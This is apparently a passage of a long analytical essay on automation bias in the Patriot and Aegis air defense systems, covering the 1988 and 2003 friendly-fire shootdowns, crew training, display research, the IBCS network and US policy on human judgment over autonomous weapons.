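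The study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But these appear to be percentages of all the easy rounds with an algorithm, and the algorithm was right in only about half of those. If so, both groups rejected more than 80% of the correct advice, which is implausible. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of automation bias, but it leaves the study without a usable estimate of aversion.

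### How much this says about a real crew

The surveys' time limit of seven to ten seconds was roughly realistic. It is close to Hawley's estimate for the Tornado crew, although the British inquiry allowed about a minute. Other differences from real operations probably make the surveys understate the problem. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and may never form an independent view. The advice was also wrong about half the time, but a real system may be right for months, and research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds more automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate.

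But real crews have far more training than survey participants, can query the track, and know that a mistake could kill a friendly pilot. Those differences should make them more careful. Fear of an incoming missile could make them more or less careful, since it gives them equally strong reasons to identify the track correctly and to fire.

Skitka's experiments resemble Patriot more closely in that the aid was usually right and the students had other work to do, but the students' errors had no consequences for them. It seems safe to conclude that people check a reliable machine less than they should, and that skill and some kinds of teaching can help. The percentages can't be assumed to hold for air defense, because none of these experiments tested a trained missile crew.

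### What the Army Research Laboratory found

The best evidence about Patriot crews comes from the laboratory's own inquiry. In the summer and fall of 2004, Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss, and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than another account of who pressed which button.

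According to Hawley, the developers had automated most of the work without establishing what remained for the operators, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Upgrades had not fully fixed the known classification faults, and neither training nor written procedures warned crews about them. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested this. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials commonly dismissed them as training issues to fix later, then left most of them unfixed. Hawley, a human-factors specialist, extends this criticism to the Army's specialists in the field.

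The training relied on what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills." Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the battery, by repeating a fixed routine. Evaluations tested the same routine, so a crew that performed it well looked ready for combat. The board considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. A crew could meet the Army's standard without learning to handle an ambiguous track, so these criticisms are consistent with the British finding that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained.

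The Army also tended to assign inexperienced people to the battery shelter and the battalion coordination center, where crews made the firing decisions. After the 1991 war, it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question," and users believed it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

This diagnosis is fairly convincing. Hawley had warned of similar problems in 1992, so it was not simply hindsight, and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training. But Hawley reconstructed it from two accidents, and it supports his own earlier warnings. It also does not explain why other crews behaved differently. Alpha Battery had presumably received similar training, yet it held its fire on the second F/A-18. Alpha Battery also had more time, which suggests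 that time may matter as much as culture.

The diagnosis also leaves open who was biased. A crew that has heard only that the system is reliable, and knows nothing of its faults, is not irrational to trust it. Hawley likewise warns against blaming the operators too much. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the error to the organization, rather than to individual psychology, when its procedures lead people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves.

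### The Army's habits and the Navy's

If organizations can create automation bias, two services with similar equipment might differ in how much of it they have. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis for this reason. Both systems can identify tracks automatically, recommend targets for a person to engage, or fire unless someone stops them. The study argues that Army practice favored the machine, while Navy practice favored people.

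| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Function that fires without approval | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" doctrine |
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Training and doctrine preferred decisions by people |
| Who identifies a track | Often the computer, with a small crew watching | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even when automatic functions are on |
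| Attitude in training | Rote drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty |

The contrast in daily practice seems real, but it is much less clear that the Navy's approach was safer. The Vincennes killed 290 people, while the two Patriot shootdowns killed three. The CSET paper cites the Vincennes as an example of how the Navy's approach can also fail, but it repeats the claim that Aegis had identified a civilian aircraft, which the Navy's inquiry does not support.

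The accident shows a weakness in relying on many people. Each extra person can catch an error, but can also introduce one that the next person may pass on without checking. The Vincennes had far more people working on the track than a Patriot shelter could hold, yet the captain depended on a few people who were partly repeating one another. Skitka's pairs of students also did no better than students working alone.

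The 1991 manual is weaker evidence of caution than it first appears. It warned crews that IFF might malfunction, but also told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Navy published this three years after shooting down an airliner that could not have given a military reply. A crew that doubted its equipment could still follow the manual and fire on the wrong aircraft.

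The comparison has other problems. The CSET study counts three Patriot friendly-fire incidents in 2003, but in one of them an F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery, which is little evidence of how Patriot crews used automation. The study justifies the Army's automatic default with a passage about ballistic missiles, which leave much less time than the Vincennes had. It also doesn't report how often either service made similar decisions correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate for each. The study does establish the narrower point that similar machines can leave very different amounts of work to people, depending on an organization's rules and training.

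### What the operator's approval is worth

A simple model helps to show when a human check is useful. Suppose that over some period the machine proposes f false targets, and the operator approves a share b of them. Then:

false engagements = f × b

If b is 0.95, the operator approves 19 of every 20 false targets and prevents only one wrongful shot. In semi-automatic mode a person would still press the button every time, but the result would be almost the same as in automatic mode. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

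Nobody has published a reliable value of b, the share of wrong recommendations that operators follow, for Patriot crews. Among Skitka's students, b was about 0.65, or 0.43 for those who had learned about automation bias. The reporter Riggs described hundreds of false tracks around the 2003 invasion. If 200 of them had been recommendations to fire, two wrongful shots would put b at 0.01. Many of those tracks probably never led to a recommendation, so the true figure could be much higher. A single average would also obscure that crews are more likely to approve a convincing error than an obvious one.

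Operators can make the opposite error too, by vetoing a real threat. Suppose that the machine correctly proposes r real threats and the operator blocks a share v of them. Let W again be the cost of a wrongful shot and L the cost of letting an attacker through. Compared with firing at everything the machine proposes, the operator has these effects:

harm prevented = f × (1 − b) × W

harm added = r × v × L

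The check is worth having if the first is larger, which rearranges to:

(1 − b) ÷ v > (r ÷ f) × (L ÷ W)

The left side is the probability that the operator vetoes a false target divided by the probability that the operator vetoes a real one. A rough example treats Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 as the machine's proposals, so r is 9 and f is 2. The losses below are the ones invented earlier for a conventional missile, a chemical missile and an airliner.

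| Situation | W ÷ L | How many times likelier a false target's veto must be | Highest tolerable v if b is 0.95 | Highest tolerable v if b is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly jet, conventional missile | 2 | 2.25 | 2.2% | 16% |
| Friendly jet, chemical missile | 1/20 | 90 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Airliner, conventional missile | 290 | 0.016 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an operator who approves 95% of false targets and vetoes more than about one real missile in 45 does more harm than good. In the last row, a wrongful shot counts as so harmful that even blocking every shot would be better than firing automatically. The number of false proposals in 2003 was probably higher than two, which would make the operator's check more valuable in every row.

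An operator who knows only what the computer knows cannot veto false targets at a higher rate than real ones. The ratio is then 1, which fails the test in the first two rows. If told to be more skeptical, the operator would block more of both. To do better, the operator needs separate evidence, such as another sensor's track or knowledge of a friendly flight. Repeating the same IFF query does not provide it.

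A delay that prevents an interception also counts as a veto. By the rough timings given earlier, a crew checking tracks one at a time could leave at least three of eight simultaneous missiles without an interceptor, so v would be at least 0.375. If the ratio of real to false targets is the same as before and the warheads are conventional, the operator would have to catch more than 84% of false targets to make up for the missed interceptions.

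Improving the machine may help less than expected, because a crew that sees fewer errors may approve a larger share of the false targets that remain. Suppose that engineers cut the number of false targets from two to one, and the crew starts approving 95% of them instead of 50%. False engagements then fall only from 1 to 0.95 on average. These numbers are invented, but experiments on reliable automation suggest that the effect is real. The upgrade could still save lives, since a crew that trusts the machine more will probably also veto fewer engagements of real missiles.

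## Correcting the equipment, the crews and the chain of command

At different times after the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003, the US military tried all five of the main ways to make another less likely. These were better sensors, better displays, better crews, a second decision maker, and tighter limits on who could authorize a shot.

| Correction | What speaks for it | Main cost | How its failure would show |
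|---|---|---|---|
| Better sensors or IFF | Gives the crew evidence it did not have | Large sums and years of work, but few seconds in battle | Friendly aircraft with broken transponders or wrongly matched tracks still look like threats |
| Better display | Helps the crew use correct data that it already has | New software and retraining; may save seconds | Officers report the wrong height or course while the computer has the right one |
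| Better crew | Can handle cases that the engineers did not foresee | Longer training and longer postings | Crews pass their drills but make mistakes when a test departs from the script |
| Second decision maker | May know something that the first does not | More staff, and seconds for every target | The second person approves almost everything, or real missiles get through during the check |
| Tighter authority | Can stop a wrongful shot whatever caused the error | Little money, but possibly the whole time available to fire | Missiles land while the crew waits for permission |

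A correction also has to address what actually went wrong. A better radar would not have helped the Vincennes crew, because the ship's radar data were already correct. In the Tornado shootdown, the computer made the mistake, so a clearer display would have helped little; it would have shown the crew the same mistake more clearly.

### The Navy's orders after the Vincennes

Rear Admiral Fogarty found no equipment breakdown that contributed to the shootdown, so most of his recommendations to the U.S. Department of Defense concerned how people used the equipment. He asked the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, to consider redesigning the large screens to show altitude. He also wanted the IFF panel to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected.

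The panel change would have addressed the probable source of the F-14 report, and it adds no time in battle because it removes a manual step. It could still fail if another aircraft close to the selected one replied.

Other recommendations dealt with the crew. Fogarty wanted the ship to stop using the captain's air-warfare adviser as a radio talker, and to strengthen the post of the junior officer who coordinated air defense. The second recommendation is supported by the ship's tapes, which show the officer pressing "engage" four times in the last minute or so before launch, when the computer was prompting him to select a weapon. General Crist thought putting an inexperienced officer in the post had removed a second check on the reports reaching the captain.

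Admiral Crowe wanted one of these two officers to confirm any important report, such as a loss of altitude, that arrived just as the captain was about to fire. Confirming it would have taken only the few seconds needed to read the altitude twice.

Fogarty also wanted crews to practice holding fire. He suggested live missile exercises in which some of the target drones would fly like airliners and transmit civil IFF codes while close to simulated attackers. Ordinary target practice doesn't test whether a crew would spare an airliner, because everything in the sky is a target.

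He recommended no change to the rules of engagement, but Crist ordered a correction to the task force's standing guidance, which told ships to label "all" tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". This may have been the most useful correction for the effort it took. Every airliner from Iran received that label, so it was almost no evidence that this one was dangerous, yet Crowe had relied on it in arguing that the false F-14 report made little difference.

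Fogarty wanted the International Civil Aviation Organization to revise the routes over the Gulf. In the meantime, he wanted it to have airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing, because ships were unlikely to judge an aircraft at that height a threat. Crist rejected a further proposal, on radio warnings, because he considered the task force's revised warning adequate.

Defense Secretary Carlucci approved the report in August 1988 and sent it to the Secretary of the Navy for action. According to the Los Angeles Times, he also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. The testing was based on the idea that some people cope with this kind of pressure much better than others, which is probably true, but later experiments suggested that even experienced officers make many of the same mistakes.

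### TADMUS and the search for a better display

Those experiments were part of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program the Navy started because of the Vincennes incident. One part designed displays, and another trained teams. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the display work.

Before building anything, the researchers watched experienced officers use existing displays in simulated operations near a coast. The officers mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033, for example, and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones. Some kept their first judgment of a track throughout the exercise, whatever they learned later. These errors closely resemble those proposed in competing explanations for the false reports aboard the Vincennes. They don't show which explanation is right,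 but they make it less likely that the crew was unusually bad.

The designers chose not to have the computer make more of the decision. They wanted it to arrange the existing data so that officers had less to remember. In the later version of their prototype, selecting a track brought up several panels:

- A summary of the track's data included an arrow that showed whether it was climbing, level or descending.
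- A side view replayed the track's past heights and distances, and marked the reach of its weapons and the ship's.
- A timeline listed the actions that the ship's orders called for, when to take them, and which ones the crew had already taken.
- A list set out the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, along with the assumptions behind that judgment.

The list of evidence addressed "scenario fulfillment" most directly. For Flight 655, it might have shown the climb and the civil IFF code next to the report of an F-14. The arrow showing altitude trend was much simpler, and Crowe had asked for something like it in 1988. Yet in 1996 Morrison and colleagues still wrote that officers using conventional systems had to infer the trend. The Navy's display changes seem to have been slow to reach the fleet.

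The researchers tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team worked through four crowded and ambiguous scenarios, two with the prototype beside the team's usual displays and two without it. At set times, the researchers asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

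Teams using the prototype picked out significantly more of the important tracks early and midway through the scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time passing basic data by voice. The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

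These results are good, but they mostly show that teams got better at noticing and responding to threats. The published measures do not include how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams shot down. A display that makes a crew quicker to defend itself could cause more wrongful shots if it does not also help the crew tell attackers from airliners. The officers thought the list of evidence would help with this, but the experiment could not separate the effect of one panel from another.

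The number of tracks that teams warned or aimed a fire-control radar at did not change either. The researchers suggest that officers with a clearer picture may have felt able to hold back from provocative steps. It is also possible that the prototype had no effect on those decisions.

Most TADMUS experiments used teams of three or five people, and the training improved their performance under stress. In one test, team training made a significant difference, but the level of stress had no clear effect. The simulated pressure may have been too mild to reproduce the combat stress that prompted the research, since participants knew they were not in danger.

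### Giving Patriot's operators more control

After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's permission to fire. This took effect quickly and required no new equipment, but the Army needed a correction it could keep in place during a longer war.

The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator oversight and control of major system actions", which would require new software, displays and training. But it also expected future Patriot crews to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then have the least time to check each target, even though the need to check would be greatest.

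The Army told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that it was already changing Patriot's hardware, software and procedures, but gave no details. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes one of the changes, a control called Weapon Safe that stops missiles from launching until an operator consents to the engagement. Before the Army added it, some units had routinely kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic shots, the same precaution that failed to protect the F/A-18.

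Weapon Safe presumably removes the problem of 2003, when an order to ready the launchers was in effect an order to fire. It requires little more than the time to decide and press a button, but it gives the operator no new evidence. If it failed, one would find in the records that operators had consented to almost everything the computer proposed.

The Army wrote a larger package of fixes, a software release called Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults that had surfaced in Iraq. It planned to test the release together with a new fire coordination center in the battalion's command post. According to Hawley, the center resembled the combat information center on an Aegis ship. If the center worked, it would take over the firing decision from the battery shelter and the battalion's existing coordination center. The air defense branch was in effect conceding that leaving this decision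 to two people in a van was "no longer viable".

The center's advantage was that more people, with a wider view of the airspace, would make the decision. Hawley wrote that the center had to prove that it gave its crew the extra awareness needed for more accurate decisions, and that it did so in time.

Taking time to consult the center could reduce the number of missiles engaged. Suppose it added 15 seconds to each decision, a figure invented for illustration. The earlier estimate of two to five missiles engaged in 160 seconds would then fall to between one (160 ÷ (80 + 15)) and three (160 ÷ (30 + 15)).

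The benefit depends on how far the second decision maker's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose that an operator approves 65% of false targets and blocks 5% of real ones, and that someone at the center would do the same. A missile leaves only if both approve:

| | False targets fired on | Real missiles blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 65% | 5% |
| Two people who err independently | 42% (0.65 × 0.65) | About 10% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) |
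| Two people who always agree | 65% | 5% |

In the last row, the battalion spends 15 seconds per missile and gains nothing. This could easily happen if both people see the same symbol from the same radar. A second decision maker is much more useful with a separate source of information, such as an airborne radar's track of the aircraft.

### The 2006 user test

Hawley's team, which evaluated the human side of the test, watched the test unit prepare from the fall of 2005 through the summer of 2006 and became alarmed. The soldiers were completing the scheduled training events without reaching the required performance. Too little of the training dealt with fighting the air battle, the standards were inadequate, and crews got poor feedback. The team had described the same weaknesses in an earlier report.

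Fratricides were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, including dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. The new software and the fire coordination center had not solved the problem, but Hawley gives no counts, so the test cannot show whether they had made Patriot safer than it was in 2003.

The poor training also made it hard to identify why the failures occurred. A crew might fire on a friendly aircraft because the software was wrong, the center did not work, or nobody had taught the crew to use either. Hawley calls this a "hollow test", held on schedule but teaching the Army little about the system. The testers also rewrote test events to suit what the crews could manage. This would normally make a system look better than it is, so the fratricides that still occurred are more worrying.

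The Army's evaluators concluded that Post-Deployment Build 6 demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team still came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software, on the promise that the Army would fix the problems later. The request for release mostly left out the problems with training and human performance.

It was also unclear who was responsible for correcting those problems. When a test reveals a fault in the equipment, the program manager must produce a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors the progress. The evaluator judged that it could tell the commands that train soldiers about a problem, but had no authority to demand a similar plan from them. This probably explains much of why the Army improved Patriot's software faster than its crews.

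Most of this account comes from Hawley, who had argued for better training for years and took part in the events. But others reached similar conclusions. By early 2011, J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, had reported after a more recent user test that Patriot required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard", nearly the same finding as in 2006.

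### What the Army did about training

Hawley's team and the Army's air defense school tried to demonstrate better training. They combined separate simulators with new lessons and expert instructors, and taught by deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on cases at the edge of their ability. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took part, and the team judged the results positive.

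Units could later buy the simulators, but according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. An army can buy equipment more easily than it can introduce a new way of teaching, and simulators can also be used for rote drills.

Developing a better crew mainly takes time outside battle. Hawley cites research suggesting that people need several years of full-time work to become merely competent at jobs of this kind, and the Army's personnel system usually moved soldiers on before then. Once trained, an expert crew should be no slower in an engagement and might be faster, because it would know which tracks deserved a closer look.

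In 2017, Hawley credited the Army with improvements. It had accepted that Patriot is not always right and had added more oversight to the firing decision. Trainees now practiced handling incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught them to question the computer's classification of a track.

But the courses were not much longer, and most of the changes were additions to the old curriculum. Crew members still left their posts before they became proficient. Tests of software upgrades still produced incidents like those in Iraq, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews met something new, though Hawley again gives no counts. One would expect this pattern from crews that have learned particular answers without learning how the system goes wrong. Practicing the 2003 cases is of limited use because the next dangerous track may not look like either of them.

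### The networked successor

In 2005 the Defense Science Board expected the Army to move from Patriot to a new system, developed with European firms, by about 2015. But the Army still has 15 active Patriot battalions, according to the Congressional Research Service, and plans to add three more between fiscal 2029 and 2031. Instead of replacing Patriot, the Army is connecting its air defenses through a new command network, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), and giving Patriot a new radar.

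IBCS combines data from several sensors into what Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, commander of the Army's space and missile defense forces, called a "composite firing solution", according to the military journal The Watch. This is the strongest answer so far to the Board's complaint about isolated batteries. If one radar misclassifies a descending jet as a missile, data from another radar with a different view may correct the error. The new radar also covers all directions at once, and DOT&E reports that it will share its data through IBCS. Mode 5 IFF should also help, as long as the network passes on its replies correctly.

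A network can also spread an error, as the batteries' matching reports did before the loss of the F/A-18. If IBCS merged such reports into a single track, every screen could show the same wrong label, and crews might not be able to tell that the reports all came from the same kind of radar, or that one sensor disagreed.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that IBCS has reached initial operational capability and that the Army has approved full-rate production. It also reports plans to speed up deliveries to forces in Europe and the Pacific and to deploy the system on Guam.

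Much less is public about how well it works. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E wrote that its evaluation had not changed since a classified report of March 2023. For at least the second year in a row, it also advised the Army to finish correcting the deficiencies identified in that report and demonstrate that the corrections work.

A follow-on operational test ended on 2 October 2025 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Soldiers from a Patriot battalion used IBCS against two maneuvering cruise missiles, according to DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*, a military press release. The Army called the flight test a success, but shooting at two known targets doesn't show much about whether a crew would avoid firing on a friendly jet in a crowded sky. Earlier parts of the test may have examined this. DOT&E completed a classified assessment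 of the new radar in April 2025, and the Army planned further tests in fiscal 2026.

The Congressional Research Service puts the procurement cost of a four-battery Patriot battalion with IBCS and the new radar at about $1.792 billion, so the three additional battalions would cost roughly $5.4 billion. These figures cover whole battalions, and it is unclear how much of the money goes toward avoiding fratricide.

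The audit office of the US Congress recommended that the Army develop its newest short-range air defenses through repeated cycles of design and testing, and consider modern design tools for air and missile defense more widely (GAO 2025). The Pentagon agreed. In 2017, Hawley made a related criticism of Patriot, that by the time soldiers tested an upgrade properly, it was usually too late to change the design. Earlier trials could reveal a confusing display while it is still cheap to fix, but they would not reduce turnover among trained operators.

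Public sources contain far less information about Patriot crew training in 2025 and 2026 than about the new equipment, so it is hard to say whether Hawley's criticisms still hold. The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* reports that the Army expects the new radar and IBCS to make each battalion much more effective. But a force that is already stretched has less time to practice, and new battalions will need experienced operators whom the existing ones can hardly spare.

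The Army could settle much of this by publishing how often crews fire on friendly aircraft in unscripted tests, with and without IBCS. It would also need to report how many real missiles the same crews let through, since a crew could avoid every fratricide by never firing.

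## Writing human control into weapons policy, and what it costs in combat

The corrections to Patriot and Aegis each applied to one weapon. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy for all weapons that can find or choose targets for themselves, and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was meant partly to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. All three shootdowns fit this definition because nobody meant to hit an airliner, a Tornado or an F/A-18, even where a person deliberately fired at the track.

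The directive allows for some accidents. It calls for "acceptable levels" of risk while the weapon still does its job, and notes that this does not mean "never engaging targets". The trade-off is between losses to friendly fire and losses to the enemy. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so someone else has to choose one for each weapon.

### What the directive requires of a weapon

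The best-known clause requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) explain that the United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. A US delegation to international talks argued that an operator who is "reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, and that people can also exercise judgment through automation.

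This position helps explain the 2003 accidents. The crew that shot down the Tornado had control in the narrow sense that no missile would have launched without its approval, but it had little basis for judgment. An engineer who had narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile before the war would have exercised more judgment over that shot than the crew did, without being at the console. But this position also makes it very hard to check whether the level of human judgment is "appropriate".

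The testing clause requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behavior. After the first operational test, engineers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also test any new "operating state". A change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

The F/A-18 was lost after commanders combined two existing Patriot states, automatic mode and launchers on standby. They changed only how crews used the system, so the rules on software changes might not have applied. But another clause, which requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its testing and its operators' training, probably would have applied.

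The interface clause requires that a trained operator be able to readily understand what the system is doing. For example, the display should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform itself. The clause closely fits the F/A-18 case, where a warning that the batteries would fire as soon as their launchers were ready might have stopped the tactical director from giving the order. It fits the Vincennes case less well, because its specific demands concern the state of the weapon, and that crew was mistaken about the aircraft.

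The directive also requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended to end it or request further input from the operator. If the weapon selects targets under supervision, the operator must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a useful safeguard for a weapon that fires many times, since an operator who notices the first mistake can prevent the rest. Against an aircraft, however, the first missile may do all the damage. Patriot already had a button that destroyed interceptors in flight, but it did not save anyone in 2003.

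### Whether Patriot and Aegis escape senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot's automatic mode meets this definition even though a person can override it, and so does the Aegis function that fires without approval. A weapon that also has a semi-automatic mode still counts as autonomous.

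Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. But the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets" in local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption applies only if the weapon is protecting a fixed installation with people in it or a crewed platform such as a ship.

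Patriot and Aegis are exempt when used in this way, although the directive names neither. An Aegis cruiser defending itself against missiles fits the description almost exactly, as does a Patriot battery guarding an air base. Both systems entered service long before the directive, so any review would concern an upgrade, and the exemption covers upgrades too.

It is less clear whether the exemptions cover other uses. A Patriot battery that advances with an army, as some did in 2003, is not obviously defending a fixed installation. The directive also leaves open whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. Commanders need specific approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions.

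An exempt weapon must still meet the requirements for testing, training, interfaces and human judgment, but it skips some useful checks by senior officials. For other weapons, these officials verify before development that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they verify that the interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. The Army failed to ask similar questions about Patriot.

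An attack that leaves only seconds to respond is a good reason to let a computer fire, but it does not justify this gap in senior review, which takes place long before any attack. Long experience with these weapons is a better justification, but that experience includes shooting down the wrong aircraft.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the rule works. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt, but the Pentagon would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review (DefenseScoop, 2023). The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive, with the reason and expected duration of each.

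### The directive's status in December 2026

The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits, Breaking Defense reported. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official and also a co-author of the nine-country survey on automation bias, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

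A larger change may come from NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026. It ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and the Pentagon had not publicly announced a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore appears to have remained in force, although the Pentagon could have revised it without saying so publicly.

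The Pentagon has meanwhile moved quickly to reorganize the military's drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans to put them under a single headquarters, with an initial capability due by October 2027. It's unclear whether the headquarters will start work under the old directive or a new one.

According to Small Wars Journal's summary, NSPM-11 requires "controllable" AI, autonomous weapons that operate within the chain of command, and commanders who remain personally accountable. CSIS describes controllability in the memorandum as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. In air defense the outcome may be a destroyed aircraft, so a crew also needs to predict what the weapon will do and restrain it beforehand.

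Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to express concern about a rapid rewrite. He warned that weaker safeguards risked "friendly fire and civilian harm", DefenseScoop (2026) reported. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the draft, the committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

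### Did the shootdowns cause these demands?

The shootdowns clearly led to tighter human control over Patriot itself. Commanders put launchers on standby because of the Tornado shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire because of the F/A-18 shootdown, and the Defense Science Board then recommended more operator control. The 2012 directive is much harder to trace to these events.

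The general demand for human control is older than the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley wrote in 2017 that automated air defenses had operated for roughly 20 years under a mandate for "positive human control", which dates the mandate to about 1997, six years before the Tornado was lost. Firlej and Taeihagh call the 2012 directive arguably the first official reference to human control, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account. The Vincennes shootdown came early enough to have influenced the mandate, but Hawley does not connect the two.

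There is some evidence that the directive's drafters had Patriot in mind. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted it, later wrote about the 2003 shootdowns in detail. In a preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, he called the lessons of Patriot "vital" for understanding automation in lethal weapons. But he wrote these in 2016 and 2017, and in the preface he does not give the shootdowns as a reason for the directive.

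The directive's text also hints at a link to the events of 2003. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in 2012 that the directive's list of possible causes of failure included human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and software errors, all of which played some part in 2003. But the list also includes cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain, and is so broad that it would fit almost any accident.

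The exemption for defending bases and ships is probably the best evidence in the current text that the 2003 accidents influenced the policy, since its wording closely describes weapons like Patriot and Aegis. But the exemption also suggests that the drafters saw these largely as established weapons that should not need new approval. If the accidents had been the main motive, the policy would probably require closer scrutiny of Patriot than of other weapons.

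The debate over armed drones is a plausible rival explanation for the directive. By 2012 the United States had used armed drones for about a decade, and it was natural to ask what would happen if they no longer needed a pilot to choose the target. The timing also fits better, because the F/A-18 had been lost nine years earlier. But timing alone does not prove that the drone debate led to the directive, which covers both crewed and uncrewed platforms.

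Legal duties explain some of the directive's content. The law of war requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, and the directive relies on existing Pentagon rules for the legal review of weapons. These duties could explain why the directive protects an airliner, but they do much less to explain why it protects a friendly aircraft such as a Tornado, since the law of war is not mainly concerned with accidental attacks on one's own side. The drafters wanted to prevent those attacks too, presumably for ordinary military reasons.

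The shootdowns were probably one of several influences on the directive. They gave its drafters a real example of the failures they were trying to prevent, but there is no public evidence that the directive would have been much different without them.

### "Positive human control" and the warm body

Hawley objects that nobody ever clearly defined the older mandate's "positive human control", and that the mandate had little effect on how the military developed or operated air defenses. Officials confidently declared that a system met the requirement even if this meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

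The directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has also lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft tries to supply one. Systems would have to allow human supervision, provide a way to intervene or end an engagement, and include a fail-safe route to manual control. They would also have to record how they selected targets and give controllers adequate monitoring data.

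This is more specific, but the Patriot of 2003 would have met much of it, since it had supervisors, overrides and a semi-automatic mode. The clearest failure would have been in record-keeping, because the data recorders in one battalion reportedly did not work. A system can have every listed feature and its operator may still fail to recognize the one track in thousands that calls for intervention.

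The current directive comes closer to addressing Hawley's concern by requiring the services to certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. But the crew that shot down the Tornado also counted as fully trained, and the value of certification depends on how operators are tested. It would be better to require crews to show, in unscripted trials, that they stop a large share of false engagements without blocking many real ones.

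The directive gives the Pentagon's operational test office much of the responsibility for such trials. The Arms Control Association reports that the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
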